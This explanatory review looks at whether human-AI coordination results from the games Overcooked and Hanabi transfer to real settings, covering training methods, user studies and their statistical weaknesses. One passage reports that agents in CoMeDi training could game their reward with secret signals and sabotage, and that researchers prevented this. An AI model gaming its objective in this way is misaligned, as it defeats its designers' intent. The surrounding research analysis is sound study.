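# Whether human-AI coordination results from games like Overcooked and Hanabi transfer to real settings

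## What are Overcooked and Hanabi, and what would it mean for their results to transfer?

Overcooked and Hanabi are cooperative games that researchers use to test whether a trained AI agent can work with a partner it has never met. In Overcooked, a video game, the players are cooks in a shared kitchen. In Hanabi, a card game, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Both are common-payoff games, so all players receive the same reward. In a typical study, researchers train an agent, pair it with a person or with a computer model that imitates people, and take the team's score as a measure of how well the agent coordinates.

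Few of these researchers are interested in the games for their own sake. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) mentions healthcare, autonomous vehicles and robotics before it turns to Hanabi. The question of transfer is whether a finding from the game holds in settings like those, and it breaks down into several questions that need different evidence.

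### The kitchen

The research version of Overcooked is much simpler than the commercial game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because existing environments did not make coordination hard enough. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At each timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", which does whatever the square in front allows, such as taking an onion from a dispenser or setting it on a counter. Three onions fill a pot, and the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving square, which earns both players 20 points. The cooks repeat this until time runs out. Both can always see the whole kitchen.

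The layout, or map of the kitchen, varies, and five layouts are standard. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver, so a good pair divides the work accordingly. In Coordination Ring, both cooks must travel around a loop between opposite corners. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around it, but this shortcut is easy to miss.

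### The cards

Hanabi has a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card in a stack, so the top score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card, or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in one partner's hand, and uses one of eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token.

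The team loses a life when someone plays a card that does not fit, and the third such mistake ends the game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed a research version in which the team then scores zero, however many cards it had already placed. This follows the game's published rules, but much of the earlier research counted the cards successfully played before the third mistake. Average scores from the two scoring methods are therefore not comparable.

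Hints are too scarce to tell players everything about their cards. Bard and colleagues calculate a maximum of 29 hints per game, with eight from the starting tokens, at most 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team has 25 cards to place, each with a colour and a rank. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out a single red card, that card is probably playable, because the partner would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

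Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Suppose the red stack is empty and the next white card needed is the 2. Anna tells Carl that he holds a 2. It is the red 2, but Carl will assume it is the white 2 and try to play it. Ben, whose turn comes between theirs, can see Carl's card and wonders why Anna would set up a mistake. The only sensible explanation is that Ben himself holds the red 1, in a predictable position such as his newest card, and that Anna expects him to play it first. He does, Carl's red 2 then fits, and Anna has used one token to get two cards played. The move depends on players guessing why others acted, the ability for which Bard and colleagues recommended the game.

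### Why these games

Researchers use these games partly because they are fast to simulate. A computer can run a turn of Hanabi in around a tenth of a millisecond, so an agent can play millions of games in training, and researchers can repeat a test a thousand times under the same conditions. The games are also safe, since two cooks who collide in Overcooked only lose a few timesteps.

People are much less convenient to test with. Bard and colleagues point out that people have to be recruited and get tired, and that players on public Hanabi sites often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. When playing in person, people also pick up clues from a partner's eye movements and hesitations, which the rules do not count as hints.

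The other reason is that a partner's mistakes can lower the agent's reward, while a chess opponent's mistakes do not. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In both, the agent wrongly expects the human to play well. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for the worst and picks a branch where it expects 3 points, then gets 7 because the human blunders. In the common-payoff tree, it heads for the branch worth 8, but the human blunders and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. An agent can therefore become very strong at chess without any experience of people, but there is no such guarantee for an agent that has to cooperate with a person in Overcooked.

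The two games have different weaknesses as tests. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that Overcooked agents are easy to watch and interpret, and that the task at least resembles something people do. Hanabi takes more compute to train on, its agents are harder to understand, and it is further from any real task. But the original Overcooked, unlike Hanabi, hides no information from its players, so they may never need to tell each other anything.

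### The terms

Researchers usually train game-playing agents through self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and the learning process improves both sides together. In Coordination Ring, two cooks trained this way might settle on always walking clockwise. This is a convention, a shared rule that is arbitrary, since anticlockwise would work just as well, but that works only if both partners follow it. Agents can learn stranger conventions in Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would understand straight away.

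Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs to see whether they work together. In Overcooked, an agent that has learned to move clockwise around the kitchen and one that has learned to move anticlockwise block each other, although each works well with a copy of itself.

Loosely, zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practicing together first, as when a Hanabi agent plays a single game with a stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines it more strictly. Several designers must separately build agents for games they do not yet know, and they can agree beforehand only on a learning method. The problem is which method they should choose.

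Hu and colleagues give the example of a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play will settle on one of the nine, which are worth more. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so two separately trained agents will match only one time in nine, for an expected reward of about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that both can single out by reasoning alone, and two agents that recognise this score 0.9 every time. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable like the nine levers. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck leaves the game unchanged, so an agent can't work out by reasoning alone that "red" should mean "play your newest card". Their method, other-play, trains an agent with a copy of itself for which such interchangeable labels are shuffled. A convention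 that depends on "red" then fails during training, so the agent has to find one that still works when the labels are shuffled.

Other-play does not fully solve zero-shot coordination, even in theory. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that it can leave several equally good but incompatible solutions. The fix is a tie-breaking rule that all the designers share, but zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary agreements of that kind.

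Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* as the challenge of building a single agent that collaborates well with teammates it did not know before. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) define it by three assumptions in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*: the agent has had no chance to coordinate in advance, it cannot change how its teammates work, and all of them share an objective, though some may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. In Bard and colleagues' proposal for Hanabi, for example, the agent sees ten recorded games by a team it has never played with, then takes one seat in that team for a single game.

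Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, but the two can call for opposite behaviour. In the lever game, partners trained by self-play will each pull one of the nine levers, so the best response, meaning the policy that scores highest with a given partner or pool of partners, is also to pull one of the nine. The 0.9 lever would earn nothing with these partners. It is the right choice only if the partner has gone through the same reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues treat independent training as a proxy for the independent reasoning of people who face a coordination problem. That analogy is reasonable, but it needs to be checked, because a person playing Hanabi has not run other-play.

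Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning on records of human behaviour to train a model to predict what a person would do in a given situation. For Overcooked, researchers record pairs of people playing and train a model to predict, from the state of the kitchen, which of the six actions a person would choose. A human proxy is a model that plays the human's part in training or evaluation, and behaviour cloning is a common way to make one. Dizdarević and colleagues built their Hanabi proxies from nearly 148,000 games recorded on a public website, then trained them further to make them more robust. Researchers can have an agent play a thousand games with proxies like these without recruiting volunteers.

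### What a score measures, and where it holds

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. In Cramped Room, each cook can do every step of the recipe, so a fast agent could earn a decent score beside a partner who stands in a corner. That score would mostly reflect speed. A low score is also ambiguous. Gessler and colleagues distinguish partners whose conventions clash from agents that are badly trained and from agents that fail in situations they never met in training.

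External validity is whether a finding holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. It can fail even when construct validity is fine. For example, an agent might really coordinate with the Hanabi players in Dizdarević and colleagues' recordings but fail with a family playing after dinner. The recorded players all drew on a published body of strategies, the H-Group conventions, which the family has probably never heard of. Construct validity can also fail when external validity is fine. A result could recur in every Overcooked kitchen and with every group of players, but reflect the agent's speed rather than its coordination.

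### Three steps inside the word "transfer"

The claim that coordination results transfer usually covers three separate moves, and a study may support one of them without touching the others.

One kind of transfer is from a simulated partner to a real person. People learn during a game, which a fixed imitation model cannot do. For example, they notice that the other cook never gives way and start walking around it. Dizdarević and colleagues write that the ultimate validation of their human proxies requires direct play with people.

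Another kind of transfer is from one layout or player pool to another. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of their five kitchens, so success in all five does not show that any one agent could play in a different kitchen. The evaluation that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010 makes this restriction explicit. An evaluator draws a team from a pool, replaces one member with the candidate agent and records the score, then does the same with a rival. The agent that scores more over many rounds is judged the better teammate only for that domain and that pool. Later studies have not always included this qualification in their claims.

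The last step is from the game to a real task. Unlike the game, a hospital ward doesn't give the agent a complete list of actions or a running score, and it also differs in other ways that matter more.

The steps can come in any order, and progress on one can make it easy to miss a step back on another. A test with real volunteers in the same five kitchens only takes the step from simulated partners to human ones. A team that moves from Overcooked to a driving simulator where software controls the other drivers gets closer to a real task but goes back to simulated partners.

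### What is supposed to carry over

It also matters what makes the journey. It could be a trained agent, a training method or a general lesson.

The narrowest thing that could transfer is the trained agent itself. An Overcooked agent receives a description of a grid and returns one of six actions, so it cannot be applied to a task like driving a car. It can be tested with new people or in an altered kitchen, where it may or may not do well.

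A method can transfer more widely, because researchers can run it again on new material. They can record people, clone their behaviour and train a best response to the clone in driving as well as in Overcooked, provided that recordings exist. Other-play requires a list of what is interchangeable in the task. That list is short and exact in Hanabi, but it is not obvious who could write one for a busy road junction. A high score in Hanabi is a reason to try a method elsewhere, but to show that it transfers, someone has to apply it in the new setting and find that it does better there than the alternatives.

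A lesson such as "self-play alone makes poor partners" can transfer even if none of the agents or methods from the games do. When several conventions work equally well, self-play picks one arbitrarily, and an unfamiliar partner may have picked another. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Robots from separate training runs that settled on a side at random would crash half the time. This mechanism isn't specific to Hanabi or Overcooked, so the lesson should apply wherever the mechanism does. If the law already sets which side to take, and the designers build the law into training, this particular clash disappears. Even where the lesson holds, it doesn't establish which method would make a good partner, or that any existing agent is one.

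## What happened when people played Overcooked with trained agents?

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test an argument they illustrate with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent assumes the human will make the reply that is worst for it, so the 3 points it expects are a minimum, and a human error can only raise its score. In the common-payoff tree, the agent assumes the best possible reply, so the 8 points it expects are a maximum, and an error can only lower the score, in the example to 1.

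In the common-payoff tree, the agent has no estimate of how often the human errs. If the human picks the wrong reply with probability p, the branch that can yield 8 is worth 8 − 7p on average. If the other branch always yielded 5, the agent should choose it once p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. But an agent that has only played with copies of itself has no reason to expect errors.

Mixed teams of people and self-play agents had already done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suspected that the agents' individual skill might explain this, so they designed kitchens where coordination would be hard. They predicted that agents trained with other agents would do much worse with people, and that training with a model of human play would help.

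### Building the imitation models

To model human play, Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for money, and recorded them playing for about 1,200 timesteps. They threw out recordings that stopped early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have managed alone. In Cramped Room, that meant anything below 220 points, or 11 soups. This left about 16 recordings in most kitchens and 12 in Forced Coordination.

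They split each kitchen's recordings at random into two groups and used behaviour cloning to train an imitation model on each. They used one model as a training partner and kept the other as a human proxy for testing, so that an agent couldn't score well just by learning its training partner's quirks.

Because there were so few recordings, the researchers gave each model a hand-designed summary of the kitchen in 64 numbers, such as the relative position of the closest onion. The model then returned a probability for each of the six actions. The models still got stuck at times, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a model act at random after three timesteps in the same position. They trained five versions of each model and picked one by hand, making sure that the test proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, because they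 expected a real person to play better than an imitation of one. When paired with themselves, most of the models scored about as well as an average person in three of the kitchens. They scored significantly lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Carroll and colleagues then trained three main kinds of agent for each kitchen. The first learned by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents practised in pairs and the method repeatedly replaced the worst with a copy of the best that had slightly different training settings. The third, the human-aware agent, practised with the imitation model. In most kitchens it began with self-play and gradually switched to the imitation model, because agents paired with a competent imitation model from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

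In simulation, the self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with themselves but badly with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even a plain imitation model playing in their place. The human-aware agent did much better, coming closer to the score of a benchmark agent that had trained with the test proxy itself. The self-play agent fell well short of that benchmark, so its low score can't be due only to the proxy's clumsiness, which would lower any agent's score.

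The researchers also tried planning programs in two of the kitchens. A planner with an exact model of its partner did well, but one that relied on the training model and then played with the test proxy often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. This happened partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from both the planner and its partner to keep the computation manageable.

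### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 participants on Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one type of agent, for 400 timesteps in each of the five kitchens. The type of agent made a statistically significant difference to the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, people also scored significantly higher with the human-aware agent than pairs of people had scored together.

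The advantage appeared in only three of the five kitchens, though. In the other two, the human-aware agent did about as well as the better of its rivals. Carroll and colleagues suspect the differences come from how well the imitation models and the training worked in each kitchen. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation models were very poor, so the agent trained with a partner that played quite differently from the people it later met.

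The result also depends on which games are counted. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from the analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, for example by getting in its way, perhaps because participants knew their partner was an AI. With these games included, the overall effect shrank (F(2,250) = 4.10) and the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for the smaller F as well, but the correct value is about .02. Excluding uncooperative people from a study of cooperation is reasonable, but the researchers decided to do so after inspecting the games, and the advantage over self-play is not secure without those exclusions.

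Even with these games excluded, the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that the lead shrank because people adapt to their partner. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to take one route to the serving square, even when a person was standing in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The proxy is a fixed imitation model that can't learn to adapt like this, so it exposes faults that a person would work around. The human-aware agent had fewer such faults, so it had less to gain from people adapting.

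This seems plausible, but it is based on watching the games, not on measuring how people's play changed. The simulation and user study results also come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and updated the simulation results without running the user study again.

It is also unclear why training with the imitation model helped. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and would wait beside it while the person filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent learned to use both, perhaps because it had learned something about how people cook. But imitation models also behave more randomly than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with one encounters a wider range of situations. The agent might have done better because fewer situations were new to it at test time (better state coverage), and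 not because the model imitates people.

Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-based training should make agents more robust and planners can work out a move from any position, yet both still did badly with the proxy. The first point is not very convincing, since three agents that train together may end up playing in much the same way. The researchers did not run an experiment that separated the two explanations, and they accepted that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

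### Training without human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dropped the imitation model and trained an agent entirely with simulated partners. They argued that an agent needs varied partners, which neither self-play nor ordinary population training provides. Their two-stage method is called Fictitious Co-Play.

In the first stage, the researchers create the partners by training 32 agents separately through self-play. The agents differ only in the random numbers they start from, but this can be enough for one to end up walking clockwise around Coordination Ring and another anticlockwise. The researchers keep three snapshots of each agent: one from the start, when it acts at random; one from when it earns about half of its eventual reward; and one from the end of training. This gives them 96 partners of widely varying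 skill.

In the second stage, they freeze these cooks and train a new agent as a best response to the whole pool, drawing a partner at random for each game. The frozen partners can't learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues' agents did much worse without the early snapshots in the pool. When an agent played with a human proxy, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with the snapshots and 4.7 without them. With a partner that acted at random, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.0. An agent that has only practised with experts apparently plays badly when its partner doesn't do its share. Varying the design of the partners' neural networks as well brought no further improvement.

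Strouse and colleagues then tested the method with 114 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person played with agents from every training method, so differences in skill between participants mattered less than in the 2019 study. The main alternatives were a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, and a human-aware agent trained with an imitation model. People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of these (p < .001 in each case), and it did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred, and on average they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative.

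People in the study again scored higher with the human-aware agent than with the self-play agent (p < .001), which confirmed part of the earlier result. The human-aware agent did not deliver significantly more soups than the population-trained agent, but people liked it better (p = .003).

Records of the games suggest why the new method worked. People rarely moved, which agents trained only with competent partners seldom encounter. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved on about 35% of timesteps, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it got blocked less often. It also used the two pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one, a habit Carroll and colleagues had noticed in their self-play agents.

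Carroll and colleagues had concluded that self-play makes poor partners and that designers should train agents with models of people. The new results support the claim about self-play but cast doubt on the remedy. Agents that had never trained with a person or a model of one worked better with people than agents that had. This also makes the state coverage explanation look more likely, because a pool of random, half-trained and expert cooks exposes an agent to many different situations but gives it no information about people.

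However, the comparison with the human-aware agent was slightly uneven. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and trained the imitation partner on half of that data, while each of the 2019 models used six to nine recordings of similar length. They report results comparable to the earlier ones, but a model with more data might still have narrowed the gap. Their own agent's training used no human data, but the project still relied on some, because the researchers chose the size of the partner population by testing agents with a human proxy. Average deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 self-play partners to 10.6 with 32, and then levelled off.

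Strouse and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a known and fixed reward, and that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large pool of simulated partners. If people approach a task with aims that the reward doesn't capture, no amount of variety among the simulated partners will reveal this.

### Searching for different and difficult partners

Much of the variety in Fictitious Co-Play comes from chance, so its 32 separate training runs could still arrive at similar strategies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) presents CoMeDi, a method designed to produce variety. It trains one convention after another and rewards each new one for scoring well in self-play but badly in cross-play with the earlier ones.

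An agent can satisfy this rule by cheating. It might put a plate in an odd place as a secret signal and stop working if its partner doesn't respond as expected. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by starting some training games with a random mixture of old and new partners, then switching to self-play without warning, so that an agent that had already begun to sabotage the game lost points it could have earned. Once they had eight conventions, they trained a single agent to play well with itself while imitating all eight.

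Twenty-five people on Prolific played with this agent in the Cramped Room and Coordination Ring layouts. In Coordination Ring, teams averaged a score of 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with a version that lacked the protection against sabotage, and 2.08 with a self-play agent.

Sarkar and colleagues also had people play with a human expert who had trained to adapt to different styles. These pairs averaged 3.25 in Coordination Ring, and the researchers concluded that their agent had surpassed human-level performance. That conclusion depends on only one expert and eight partners, and the difference barely reached significance (p = .045). The eight partners were not among the 25 Prolific participants, and they played in person instead of online. They had also played with all the AI agents beforehand, which may have given them useful practice. The agent's lead over the expert was clearer in Cramped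 Room, but one participant there said the agent could have earned the same score by itself.

The researchers also checked which of the eight conventions people's games resembled. In Coordination Ring, a little under half of the situations they examined clearly matched one. Based on those matches, 20 of the 25 participants mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found. Yet the self-play agent had the lowest average score of the four agents in that kitchen, probably because it had learned only that convention and no participant kept to a single one throughout. The matches are an imperfect measure of human habits because the situations all came from games with the new agent, whose moves helped shape them.

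The new agent chose each move with no memory of what had happened earlier in the game. Sarkar and colleagues think this is why one participant complained that the agent sometimes broke a rhythm the two of them had settled into.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for difficult partners while the agent was still learning. They first trained a generative model on records of games between simulated cooks. The model plays as a cook whose behaviour depends on a list of 16 numbers. The researchers then froze the model and trained a second program, the adversary, to find numbers that produce a cook the agent plays badly with. As the agent practises with that cook and improves, the adversary has to find different numbers.

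Chaudhary and colleagues reward the adversary for the agent's regret, which they define as the score a cook gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent. If a cook scores 200 points with its copy and 80 with the agent, the regret is 120, and the agent has something to learn. If the adversary were rewarded just for lowering the team's score, its easiest option would be to pick a cook who stands in a corner. That cook scores nothing with its copy either, so under the regret reward the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

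Chaudhary and colleagues had forty people on Prolific each play six rounds, one with their new agent and one with each of five others. Those five included a human-aware agent of the 2019 kind, a Fictitious Co-Play agent and CoMeDi. The new agent scored significantly higher than these three in both kitchens tested. In Counter Circuit, its score was not significantly different from those of the remaining two, possibly because all three were close to the best achievable score. In the harder kitchen, where cooks can make soup from either tomatoes or onions, it scored 38% higher than the previous best method. However, participants rated it about as frustrating as the others, so its higher scores did not clearly make it a more pleasant partner.

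The p-values in this study are hard to trust. One is smaller than 10⁻¹⁷⁹, which is not realistic for 40 people who each played one round with each agent. The tests may have treated many data points from the same person as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The 38% gain could well be real, but it is unclear how precisely the study measured it.

### Who played, for how long and for what pay

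| Study | Participants | Play with each agent | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 on Mechanical Turk | Five games of 400 timesteps, with one agent type per person | No figure in the paper |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 on Prolific, all in the US | One-minute games, 20 in total across all agents | $4.00 plus $0.10 per dish |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 25 on Prolific, plus 8 in person with the expert | Two 40-second rounds in each of two kitchens | $10.33 for about 40 minutes (Prolific group) |
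| Chaudhary and colleagues | 40 on Prolific | One round | No figure in the paper |

These partnerships were very short. Strouse and colleagues paired each participant with four different agents in each kitchen, for one minute each. This suits a test of zero-shot coordination, but we can infer little from the scores about how a longer partnership would go. If people adapt as Carroll and colleagues suppose, a stubborn but predictable agent might become easier to work with after an hour. An agent that keeps disrupting the rhythm of play might become harder to put up with. None of the four studies kept people with one agent long enough to find out.

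The participants were mostly people who do paid tasks online. Strouse and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 20 earlier studies and had an approval rate of at least 95%, and their median participant was aged 25 to 34. Sarkar and colleagues required only proficiency in English, and their participants varied in their experience with Overcooked. People like these are used to following on-screen instructions and completing short tasks, and are probably more comfortable with keyboard controls than the general public.

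Pay may also have affected how participants played. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, the average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 dishes, and made up more than half of the average participant's pay. Someone who earns money for every dish has a reason to step aside for a stubborn agent, which would raise that agent's score. They also have a reason to prefer whichever partner earned them more, so the preference ratings are not fully independent of the scores. Sarkar and colleagues paid a fixed amount, but warned participants that they might reject submissions from people who consistently failed to score. Carroll and colleagues don't say whether their participants earned anything for serving soup. If participants earned nothing, that might help explain why so many preferred to get in the agent's way.

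## What happened when people played Hanabi with trained agents?

In Overcooked, a person can often get around a partner that doesn't adapt by taking another route. Working around a partner is harder in Hanabi, because two partners who interpret hints differently soon start losing lives.

Hu and colleagues, who developed other-play, examined how self-play agents use hints by having each agent play 1,000 games with itself. One agent hinted the fifth colour to make its partner discard its first card, but an agent from another training run responded to the same hint by playing its second card.

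Suppose the fifth colour is white and these two agents play together. The first agent sees that its partner's first card is useless, so it hints white. The hint identifies the partner's white cards, but neither agent uses it that way. The partner responds by playing its second card, and if that card doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses a life.

Nothing about a white hint suggests discarding, but one copy of an agent may happen to discard its first card after a white hint slightly more often than chance. The other copy then learns to hint white when a discard would help, and the habit strengthens in both. Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with themselves and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained agents. Bard and colleagues had seen the same drop a year earlier, when their separately trained agents scored only slightly above zero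 together.

### Shuffling the colours

In Hanabi, other-play shuffles the five colours, which have 120 possible orders. At the start of each training game, it draws a random order for each player, which determines how that player sees and names the colours for the whole game. A hint that one player gives as white may reach the other as blue, and in the next game as red, so giving white a private meaning no longer helps the players score. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every shuffling φ.

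Other-play shuffles the colours but can't shuffle the ranks, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. Its agents therefore tend to base their conventions on rank. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), they hint a card's rank to mean "play this", and the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. Conventions that treat all colours alike also work when the colours are shuffled. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used any colour hint to mean that the partner should play its fifth card.

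Other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that also practised predicting which of their own cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These scores include cards already placed when a team ran out of lives, which happened in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Different people played the same decks with the two agents, and the other-play agent did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two (p = .004).

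The self-play agent in this test had looked like a good partner in simulation, where it averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues treat high cross-play scores as necessary for playing well with people, but this agent's results show that they are not sufficient.

The comparison with 9.15 also makes the other-play agent's score of 15.75 look more impressive than it was. A hand-coded agent had already averaged about 15 with people, and pairs of people on the website hanab.live average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). These figures come from different players and conditions, so the comparison is rough.

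### Taking hints literally

Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to start without any conventions by separating what a hint literally reveals from what a player infers about why it was given. If a partner hints that a card is green, the card is certainly green. To infer from the hint that the card is also playable, the player has to rely on a shared convention of hinting only playable cards.

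The method starts from an imaginary player that acts at random. A level 1 agent interprets everything its partner has done so far as if this random player had done it. The agent still takes the hint about the green card as true, but infers nothing more from the partner's choice to give it. But when the agent plans ahead, it assumes that both players will act sensibly from now on, so it is worth giving a partner useful information.

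A small game shows why the agent needs both assumptions. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who can't see it, can guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light, which loses no points but has no fixed meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game and earn 1 point.

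Self-play agents used the light to signal which pet it was. Agents from separate runs agreed on the light's meaning about half the time, winning 10 points when they agreed and losing 10 when they didn't. An agent that expected Bob to guess at random quit, because showing him the pet wouldn't have helped him guess. The level 1 agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points in every pairing.

A level 2 agent interprets its partner's past moves as those of a level 1 agent. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the level 2 agent infers that the partner probably has information that counts against it. A level 3 agent treats its partner as level 2, and so on. This reintroduces conventions, but they follow from the level below rather than from chance during training.

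Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, each level has exactly one solution. Designers who work separately should therefore end up with the same agent, apart from noise in training. They don't need a list of interchangeable labels, as they would for other-play. But the proof covers only turn-based games. The cooks in Overcooked move simultaneously, so designers would first have to agree on an order for the cooks' moves, and that order can change the result.

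Level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points with themselves and 20.85 in cross-play, so a score of nearly 21 is possible in Hanabi without conventions. Both the colour and the rank were known for more than 60% of the cards they played. Level 4 agents averaged 23.76 in cross-play, compared with 21.77 for other-play.

Hu and colleagues tested agents with an imitation bot rather than with people. The bot was trained on human games and was a forerunner of the human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues built. Other-play agents averaged 8.55 with the bot, level 1 agents 13.56 and level 4 agents 16.76. The researchers expected a similar advantage with people, but noted that their method does not reproduce how people discard in ways a partner can easily predict or adapt to each other during a game.

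### A high score with an unpopular partner

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, recorded scores and also asked people what they thought of their partners. They compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, a program with handwritten rules that include common human conventions. Twenty-nine people each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. They did not know which agent was which.

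The researchers expected people to do better with the other-play agent and to prefer it. They found no significant difference in score (p = .709), though a study of 29 people can't prove that the agents were equally good. Participants favoured SmartBot on every comparison except mental workload. They trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better.

Three participants scored 24 points in at least one game with the other-play agent. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The workload result was split partly because some people had stopped trying to work with the other-play agent. After it failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

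Novices rated the two agents about equally, while experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do when a partner has unfamiliar habits. SmartBot follows conventions that experienced players already know, so they may have been reacting to each agent's conventions rather than to how it acquired them. MIT reported in *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent, which is too strong a description of the novices' reaction.

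### Eight agents and 241 people

In a much larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for a quality that could be measured in games between AI agents and would predict how people rate an agent. Designers could then train agents for that quality without having people play thousands of games.

The researchers had a large set of published agents play 125 games in every pairing, then chose eight that behaved differently. Three of these, RandomBot, HolmesBot and SmartBot, follow handwritten rules. The other five were learned agents, namely an other-play agent, Off-Belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4, and an Any-Play agent, whose training resembles Fictitious Co-Play.

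Most of the 241 participants came from a pool of research volunteers at MIT. Each played eight games, four with one agent and four with another, with the first game in each set for practice. They received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score. After each set, they rated statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing". The researchers combined six of these answers into a teamwork rating with a range of about 35 points.

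RandomBot came last, and a partner that bad can produce a correlation almost by itself, so the results without it are more informative. Among the other seven agents, the score a person and an agent achieved together correlated only weakly with the teamwork rating (r = 0.20), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The agent's average score with unrelated AI agents had almost no relationship with the rating (r = 0.05, not significant).

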